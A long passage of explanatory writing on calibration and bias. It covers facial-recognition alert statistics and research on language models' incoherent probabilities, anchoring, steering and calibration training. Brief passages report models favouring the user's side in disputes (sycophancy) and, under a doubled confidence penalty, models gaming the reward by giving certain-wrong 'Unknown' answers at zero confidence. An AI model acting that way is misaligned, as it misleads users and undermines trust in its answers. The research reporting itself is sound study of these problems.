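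Most of the police system's alerts are true, whereas the checkpoint alarm in the first section was right only 8.3% of the time. People on the watchlist are much rarer than impostors were at the checkpoint, with roughly one true alert for every 1,700 faces compared with one impostor in every 100 travellers. But the police system raises a false alert for only about one face in 313,000, while the checkpoint alarm sounded for 10% of genuine travellers. Alarms for a rare target can therefore be mostly right, as long as false alarms are rarer than true ones.

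### Same false-alarm rate, no true alarms

The two police forces had almost the same rate of false alerts, so the transport police's poor result is not evidence of a worse algorithm. However, a single event is weak evidence of a rate, since one false alert in 330,000 faces is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 per million.

The real difference is in the number of true alerts, since 330,000 faces would have produced nearly 200 at the Metropolitan Police's rate. Either very few people on the transport police's watchlist passed the cameras, or the system failed to recognise them. The counts don't show which, because nobody records a wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert. The police could find out by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

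Records from other places show that location alone can make a large difference to the alert rate. An extract from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 40 alerts over four days in the city centre, or one for every 1,800 faces. One day at Manchester airport led to two alerts from 12,113 faces, about one in 6,000. The watchlists were similar in size.

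A different threshold would not have fixed the station trial. Raising it might have removed the false alert but could not have produced a true one. Lowering it would have helped only if wanted people were passing with scores just below the cut-off, and it would not have reduced false alerts. If the watchlist was too small or listed the wrong people, the remedy is to change the watchlist or the location. Choosing locations by past arrests risks the feedback loop seen with predictive patrols.

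The chance that an alert is true also varies by location around the average of 99.5%. With a false-alert rate of 3.2 per million, that chance is at least 95% only where at least one face in 16,500 produces a true alert. On 6 August the cameras near Leicester Square scanned 28,189 people and raised one alert, which was true. If that day was typical, an alert there has about a 92% chance of being true. In Deptford, with seven true alerts from 2,871 faces, the figure is 99.9%. An officer who wants to be 95% sure should therefore treat the same similarity score differently in the two places.

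### Reading the alarm

A true alert means that the person is on the watchlist, but officers may not have grounds to arrest them. The 2,435 alerts led to about 1,265 arrests, or 52%. Big Brother Watch (2025) said of the previous year's figures that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. An officer who takes an alert to mean that the person is on the watchlist will be right 99.5% of the time, but one who takes it to mean that the person should be arrested will be right about half the time.

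An overall rate can also hide a difference between groups. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for black people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Whether it was depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten 5.5% of the time; if 30% were, it would do so only 0.2% of the time. Ten cases can therefore suggest that a difference exists, though they are too few to measure its size.

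The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the South West Londoner. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better software, a stricter threshold or a watchlist with more people likely to pass by. But the change affects how officers should weigh evidence that contradicts an alert. The same newspaper reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

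Suppose such documents are 100 times as likely to come from a wrongly matched person as from someone on the watchlist. At the 2020 rate, the odds that an alert was right were 1 to 7, so the documents would have lowered them to 1 to 700, and officers should have let the person go. At the 2026 rate, the odds start at 186 to 1 and fall to about 2 to 1. About one in three people who produced such documents would have been wrongly matched, so further checks would be reasonable, but the officers should have become much less certain of the match.

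## Methods that detect bias

Calibration studies need outcomes, which are often missing, as they are for forecasts about 2035. An auditor can still test whether a system's answers agree with one another and whether they change when an irrelevant detail changes. If the model is open, the auditor can also examine its internal calculations.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 0.6 and, in a separate conversation, gives its opposite 0.5. It should then be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 and exactly one of them will pay, so the system loses $0.10 whatever happens. If its probabilities had added up to 0.9, a trader could have bought both tickets from it for $0.90, and the system would again have lost $0.10.

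Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turned his theorem into a measure, the largest profit a trader can guarantee per dollar of face value. In the example, the trader makes $0.10 on tickets with a face value of $2, so the measure is 0.05. This is also how much each answer needs to change, because moving them by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them add up to 1.

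The measure works for any set of related events. In one case, a model predicted a share's next-day return in standard deviations. It assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, so a trader could buy bets on both smaller ranges, sell a bet on the full range and keep 0.0334, or about 0.011 per dollar over the three bets.

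Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of share and date in late 2025, with each question in a separate conversation. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

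Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's probability estimates less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. The remarks included "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a guess of around 70% from someone who admitted to being an amateur. A coherence check can detect this kind of anchoring without knowing the right answer. If the remark pulls every estimate a tenth of the way towards 70%, the estimate for an event rises from 40% to 43% and the estimate for its opposite rises from 60% to 61%, so they add up to 104% instead of 100%. But the check would miss a similar pull towards 50%, because the estimates would become 41% and 59%, which still add up to 100%.

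### Consistency tests of forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether inconsistency predicts forecasting error. They built forecasters on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and asked them about events from mid-2024. One set of questions came from forecasting websites and the other from news articles. Software combined the questions into logically related groups and checked each group against one of ten rules.

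Their measure is also a trader's guaranteed profit, but it penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although their sum is also 0.1 away from 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on more than half of the pairs of opposites.

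The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency on a check and the Brier score. A high correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The second column shows the result of applying each rule to a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

| Rule | Always answering 50% | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
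| Rewording A changes nothing | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" lies within its logical limits | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "A and B" lies within its logical limits | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten rules together | Fails | 0.62 | 0.49 |

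The three rules that the lazy forecaster breaks had the highest correlations on the news questions. This makes sense because a check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything is unlikely to measure knowledge. An auditor with time for only one check should therefore ask for conditional probabilities rather than the probabilities of an event and its opposite.

General ability explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy, since stronger models tend to be better at both. Error rates on MMLU, an academic benchmark, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. Inconsistency across all ten rules had only slightly higher correlations on one measure, but on a second measure they were 0.85 and 0.66.

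### What the pattern of errors reveals

The way in which answers fail to fit can hint at the cause. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B),

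which has two positive and two negative terms. Another was

P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B),

which has one more positive term than negative.

Earlier studies of people combined their probability estimates into sums that should equal zero. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms came out near zero, those with one extra positive term came out too high, and those with two extra were about twice as far off. The models showed a similar pattern, though the larger ones deviated less. This pattern would appear if every answer were pulled towards 50%. For example, suppose each stated probability is 0.8 times the underlying one plus 0.1. The added amounts cancel when the numbers of positive and negative terms are equal, but one extra positive term leaves 0.1 and two leave 0.2.

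Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, produce this effect by combining limited evidence with a general prior. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the evidence, predicts the same pattern, and they concede that their data don't clearly distinguish between the two.

### Probabilities the model has to infer

By late 2026, leading models passed the simplest checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them a harder one, in which they had to infer a hidden fact from records. In one case, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one source, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The right answers are 0.307, 0.258, 0.114 and 0.374. They fit together because

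0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Each model answered every question in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points from figures calculated by combining their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Yet in all seven models, the probabilities of the possible hidden facts typically added up to within 2 points of 100%, so an auditor who checked only those totals would have missed the inconsistencies.

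Inconsistent answers were also less accurate. Within each model, the average error was two to five times as large when the direct and recombined figures were far apart as when they nearly agreed. This is partly because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. An operator can still send a case to a person when the gap is large.

The gap doesn't show which figure to trust. In the most inconsistent cases, the recombined figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

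### What coherence checks miss

A system can pass every coherence check and still be wrong, because the checks compare its answers only with one another. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. The bank software that counted one fraud alert three times would also pass, because the probabilities it gave, 88% for fraud and 12% for an honest payment, add up to 100%.

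In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its own recombined figures, measured in log-odds. Some of this error came from words such as "usually", which have no exact numerical meaning, but a model can misinterpret such a word and still use it consistently.

A system can also pass a coherence test by adjusting its answers to fit each other. For example, a program can take probabilities of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its complement and divide each by their total. The results, 0.545 and 0.455, are coherent, but the program has learned nothing about the event. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. An auditor who wants to know how a system behaves with separate users therefore has to ask the questions separately.

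Mathematicians have proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens, but the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.6 probability of happening and a 0.5 probability of not happening. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Paleka and colleagues tried such repairs on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. The repairs made the forecasts more consistent with the rules used for the repair, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency with other rules.

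### Tracing an answer to parts of the prompt

Open models let researchers see the probabilities of possible answers as well as the final answer. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models released between 2019 and 2024, including GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B. Each prompt reported a random number, the anchor, and asked whether a quantity such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations was higher or lower. Valencia-Clavijo recorded the probability of each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, once with a low anchor and once with an anchor 55 points higher.

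The anchor shifted the whole distribution of answers, including ones the model would rarely give. On some questions, Gemma-2B's average answer rose by more than 30 points, while the shifts in GPT-2 ranged from about 4 to 13 points. A researcher who collected only the most likely answer could miss a shift that left that answer unchanged.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's score, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose a prompt has two parts, a question and an anchor, and the score of the answer "45%" is 0 with neither, 1 with the question alone, 2 with the anchor alone and 5 with both. The anchor raises the score by 2 when added first and by 4 when added last, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The question's value is 2, and the two values add up to the full 5. The real prompts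 had four parts, so Valencia-Clavijo could calculate every combination exactly.

The attributions usually agreed with the behaviour of Gemma-2B and Phi-2, where the anchor contributed more when it was high. They mostly conflicted with the behaviour of GPT-Neo-125M. Its answers moved clearly towards the high anchor on seven of ten questions, but on eight of the ten the anchor contributed less on average when it was high.

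Such conflicts are possible because the attribution averages over all 101 answers equally. If a new anchor raised the raw score of every answer by the same amount, its measured contribution would grow, but the model's choice among the answers would not change. Shapley values also depend on incomplete prompts that no user would send, such as an anchor with no question.

Attribution can show that an answer's score depends on part of the prompt, because the researcher removes that part and observes how the score changes. It can't prove that this dependence is a bias, since a relevant number should also affect the answer. It also doesn't identify the process inside the model, and Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about that process. To get evidence about an internal cause, researchers must change the model's internal state and compare the result with that of an equally large but arbitrary change.

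### Searching for a bias inside the model

In CogBias, Huang and colleagues first measured the behaviour of three 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, by comparing their answers with and without a trigger for bias. When the models compared two texts, the order of presentation determined their choice in 30% to 66% of cases. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%.

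For the two open models, the researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). The first probes distinguished biased from unbiased conditions more than 99% of the time, but they did so by detecting an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only in the unbiased prompts.

The researchers repeated the test with instructions in both conditions, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. Accuracy was still between 94% and 99.8%. This rules out the original mistake, but the two instructions still used different words, so the probes may have detected which instruction the prompt contained rather than whether the model's answer would be biased.

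Finally, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions and subtracted a multiple of that average while the model answered, a method called activation steering. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. These were the best results among 93 combinations of steering strength and layer, each scored on 100 cases, so some of the reduction may be due to chance.

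The control condition weakens the result further, because arbitrary directions also reduced bias and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked almost as well on the others. The steering may therefore have disrupted the models' behaviour in general rather than removed a particular bias. Steering against judgement biases such as anchoring also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 ability tests by an average of 19 percentage points, while Llama's fell by less than one point.

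Warnings in the prompt made choices among listed options depend much less on position, but slightly lowered accuracy on the judgement tasks.

### An audit, step by step

Most operators can't inspect a commercial model's activations, but they can compare its answers to paired prompts. For example, the purchasing program estimates a supplier's reliability from a prompt containing an order number. The auditor first writes down the rule that changing the order number should not change the estimate. The auditor also records that anchoring predicts a higher estimate when the number is higher.

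The next step is to write new cases that show each supplier's record with the order number 80, with 99 and with no number, keeping everything else identical. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues used a similar design in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They turned 937 yes–no questions into 3,748 prompts, with one neutral version of each question and three that encouraged different biases. They also tried adding the biased remark in a later message, which is worth copying for a system that holds conversations. Their questions came from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data, so an auditor should write new ones.

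Before collecting data, the auditor decides on the smallest effect that matters. If the program skips inspections for suppliers that score above 95%, and most suppliers score between 93% and 97%, a shift of 2 points would change many decisions but a shift of 0.2 points would change few. The auditor should also fix the list of tests beforehand, because 20 tests at the usual 5% level produce one false alarm on average when there is no bias.

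The plan also needs a rule for missing answers. Jhang found that asking Gemini 3.8 Flash for five estimates instead of one changed the model's hindsight shift by 1.64 points, a statistically significant effect across 89 situations. One further situation had a missing answer, and when Jhang filled it in with the least favourable value, the effect fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant.

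The auditor then runs each prompt several times, because a model's answers vary, and logs what the system actually did. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan ran each prompt ten times and requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three limits, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the limits, and it used about 620 tokens on average at the highest limit. The finding that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring therefore covers a narrower range of reasoning lengths than the requested limits.

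Audits should also vary wording and answer format, since format alone changed the triage scores of medical chatbots. In Potash's test, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average inconsistency when each question had one wording. Across three wordings, most of GLM's inconsistency was noise around zero, which averaging would reduce, while more of Gemini's persisted. An auditor using only one wording could not have detected this difference.

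The last step is to calculate the statistics by case. Extra answers about one supplier or to one wording can't replace a wider sample, so the auditor should average the answers within each case and treat each case as one observation. A common way to get a margin of error is to draw whole cases at random, with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat thousands of times. Cases sampled as a group have to be redrawn as a group. Andrews and Sarkar, for instance, picked 50 dates at random and then two shares for each date, so they redrew whole dates.

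### Why five cases are too few

If the true effect of the order number varies between suppliers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average across five suppliers is 5/√5, or 2.2 points, and the 95% margin is about ±6.2 points. With an average shift of 4 points, the interval runs from −2.2 to 10.2, so the audit can neither establish a bias nor rule out one large enough to matter. Reducing the margin to ±2 points takes 27 suppliers, and reducing it to ±1.4 takes 50.

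More calls don't solve this. Suppose the auditor tests each of the five suppliers 100 times and the difference between paired answers also varies randomly by 5 points from call to call. Treating the 500 pairs as independent would give a margin of ±0.6, a tenth of the correct one.

Kraishan's study included 12,350 model calls but only five cases for each bias. In one experiment, models were told to restate every number in the prompt before answering, and average anchoring fell in all five cases. If the instruction had no effect, anchoring would be equally likely to rise or fall in each case, so the chance of all five changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 6.3%. Five cases therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level on this test, even if they all agree. With six cases, the chance of full agreement would be 3.1%.

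Testing more models is also no substitute for testing more cases. On loss aversion, all seven of Kraishan's models showed an effect opposite to the human one, averaging −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1. But they all answered the same five questions, and the results varied so much between questions that the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03. Five cases were enough to detect only large, uniform effects, such as the reversed framing effect, which remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

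## Trials of methods that correct bias

A remedy for bias can fail by leaving the bias in place, reversing it, or making the system less accurate on cases it used to get right, so a useful trial also measures side effects. Many of the trials below used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, and their results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

### Longer reasoning

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, published in October 2026, Kraishan tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias in language models. One might expect it to, because models solve more problems in mathematics and programming when they reason longer, and many psychologists attribute biases to quick intuition that slower thought can overrule. The test used 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases.

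The study covered seven models from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 each had a version with reasoning and one without, while GPT-5.1 was compared with itself with reasoning switched off. The models chose from a fixed scale of options in a total of 12,350 calls. The bias score is the shift in a model's answers between two versions of a scenario, as a share of the scale. It is positive when the shift is in the direction seen in humans.

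The reasoning models showed slightly more bias than their comparisons in all four families when the direction of the shifts was ignored. The differences in score ranged from 0.015 in Qwen3 to 0.056 in GPT-5.1. The pooled difference was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could be due to chance. A large benefit is unlikely, though. The comparison models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen scored between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the favourable end of the interval is a reduction of only about 4%.

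Letting the same model reason longer did not reliably reduce bias either, though some models barely lengthened their reasoning when allowed to. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the limits, and its bias stayed flat between no reasoning and about 800 tokens. The study can't show what happens when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
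| Availability (overrating what comes easily to mind) | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (sunk costs) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Only anchoring biased the models in the same direction as people. Framing had a significant effect in the opposite direction, so a remedy that pushed answers away from the human pattern would make these models' framing errors worse.

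Telling the models to restate every number lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Average anchoring fell by 0.015 from 0.163. On an eleven-point scale, the anchor would shift the average answer by about 1.6 points, and restating the numbers would reduce that shift by about 0.15 points. The instruction is easy to test but unlikely to solve the problem.

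Other studies were more favourable to reasoning. Huang, Bie and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models, as did Takenami and colleagues. Knipper and colleagues, whom Kraishan cites, found that QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models but did no better on other biases. All three studies compared models that also differ in other ways. Kraishan's comparisons for Claude and GPT-5.1 avoid this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same model, but they use only five anchoring scenarios, while Huang, Bie and colleagues used 100 questions.

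Comparing long and short answers from a single model can also mislead. In *Value Leakage* (2026), longer reasoning was associated with lower bias in Claude Opus 4.7 on eight of nine estimation questions. But most models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold, and answers that started there were also less biased in the end. The starting point may have caused both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

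Reasoning has helped most on problems that can be solved with a formula. When Jhang had models write out the calculation, most of their base-rate error disappeared, and so did a framing effect. Extra reasoning did little in a management scenario about next year's budget, possibly because there was no formula to write out.

### Instructions to ignore a fact

General instructions have had mixed results. Telling models to think like rational investors made their answers only slightly more rational, warning them against sycophancy also made them harder to correct, and asking for five estimates helped some models and harmed others. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested a more specific instruction, to disregard a particular fact, and compared it with withholding the fact.

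GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made yes–no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in 65 scenarios. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race. The ninth version showed what the model would have decided without that information, which nobody can observe for a human decision-maker who has already read the file.

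Christian and Mazor measured the distance between each answer and the blinded answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 means that race and gender raised or lowered those odds by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 3.85 means a factor of about 47.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
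| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version shown later | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, although the instructions mostly narrowed the gaps between groups. Both can happen if a model approves more applicants in every group, including some it would have refused on the facts of the case. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to answer "yes" under the first three instructions. An auditor who measured only the gaps between groups would have judged the instructions a partial success.

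Log-odds can exaggerate the practical harm. If the odds of "yes" fall from 10,000:1 to 200:1, the log-odds change a lot, but the answer is still "yes". The table therefore shows how poorly the models reproduced their blinded judgement, but it doesn't show how many decisions changed.

The method in the last row comes closest to real blinding. The conversation included a redacted version of the scenario, and the model had to judge only that version. Race and gender no longer had a detectable systematic effect, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones, perhaps because the original scenario was still in the conversation.

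Starting a new conversation with only the redacted scenario completely removes the influence of the redacted information, because the model never receives it. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 30%, but 78% of Qwen's questions still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models usually adopted it and came closer to the blinded standard than they had under any instruction.

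A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as roommates quarrelling over the dishes. The prompt always contained both sides' accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Both models favoured whichever side belonged to the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic changed its average bias from 9.34 in the user's favour to 5.94 against the user. This reversal resembles the overcorrection Jhang saw when models had to set aside a known outcome. Qwen2.5-7B's bias started at 16.10 and stayed above 11 under every instruction.

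Some of the bias returned when the model made the final decision. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Software that treats the blinded copy's verdict as final avoids this, and it can also do the redaction itself instead of relying on the model to call a tool.

Psychologists have had more success with the instruction to "consider the opposite". In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston reported that people judged evidence more fairly when they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had been the opposite. Asking people to be fair worked less well. Christian and Mazor didn't test this instruction. With a model, an operator can go further and run the opposite case, for example by swapping the labels in a dispute and checking whether the verdict changes.

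Withholding biasing information works only when a designer can identify and remove it. An order number is easy to strip from a supplier's record, but an applicant's race is harder to remove because a name or postcode may reveal it. A friend's opinion of a patient's symptoms may bias the decision but also contain information that the decision needs.

### Training on a Bayesian program's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are only 624 possible sets of preferences, so the program can store a probability for each and update them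 all after every choice.

The program's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, was right 37% of the time after both the first and the last round, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers then trained one copy of Gemma on the users' actual choices and another on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the last round.

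| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels (not in the training) | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping (not in the training) | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same order on all three tasks. The program's wrong guesses teach better than right answers because they are still sensible given the evidence. Suppose a user's first choice is both the cheapest flight and the shortest. Nobody can tell yet which feature mattered, so the program next recommends a flight that does fairly well on both. If the user cares only about price, the correct answer may be a very long, cheap flight. Training on that answer rewards a guess that the evidence did not support.

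The gains were less clear with real people. In a test with 500 participants, the trained models improved from round to round, but only some of them beat the original models, which started well because most people like cheap flights. All the systems did worse than with simulated users because people's choices often conflicted with their stated preferences. In this test, the trained models were more accurate than the exact program, which assumed that users always choose consistently.

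In an October 2026 follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues traced the remaining errors in the same Gemma models. The copy trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the copy trained on correct answers 69% of the time. When the researchers used probes to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its activations and then calculated the best flight exactly, agreement rose to 86% for the first copy and 78% for the second.

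The first copy was therefore already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The probes may also have measured the beliefs imperfectly. In another test, the researchers replaced part of each copy's internal state with one that represented different preferences. In 77% of cases, on a balanced measure where chance is 50%, the first copy's recommendations changed in the way the new beliefs implied. The second copy scored 52%, so it seems to have made little use of its beliefs.

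Training a model to imitate a teacher requires a good teacher, and a low loss doesn't show that the teacher is good. In one film-recommendation task from *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in only 7.8% of episodes. Yet models trained to imitate it had a lower validation loss than models trained to imitate Bayesian teachers, because Llama's behaviour was more predictable.

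### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of its stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from that score. A right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer at the same confidence scores 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

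If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating exactly *p*. That reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also increases its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The balance between the two parts matters because too large a confidence penalty can favor wrong answers. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.12, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

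In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about a set of documents, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed for the answer.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
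| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones, as the formula predicts. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who checked only calibration would have missed the problem. The double penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it almost to zero on another.

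Damani and colleagues used the safe version of the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on either document questions or mathematics. The table shows the expected calibration error for this method and for training on correctness alone.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: ordinary reward | Accuracy: calibration reward | Calibration error: ordinary reward | Calibration error: calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
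| Documents | Documents | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Documents | Six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward roughly halved the calibration error on new tasks, but an error of 0.21 is still far too large for a decision with a threshold of 95%. On these tasks, the model also assigned confidences totalling more than 100% to several incompatible answers to the same question. A variant trained first on written analyses of uncertainty and then on mathematics reduced the error to 0.18, but its accuracy on the new tasks fell to 43.8%.

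The calibration reward helped much more than a prompt did. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on document questions from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a model's activations to produce better-calibrated confidence figures. A probe that read Qwen3-14B's activations just before each answer was much better calibrated than the confidence the model stated. The researchers replaced the stated figures in the model's answers with the probe's figures, then trained the base version of the model on the edited text. In one example, the model had named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The edited text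 lowered that figure to 66.

This training reduced the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on the set of trivia questions used for training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. The finished model needs no probe, so it also works where an operator can see only text. The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer, and was much worse at telling right answers to the same question from wrong ones. On mathematics problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

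Training for calibration therefore carries over best to questions like those in the training set. An operator who uses a model for a new kind of work still needs labelled cases from that work to check the model's confidence, as with temperature scaling.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

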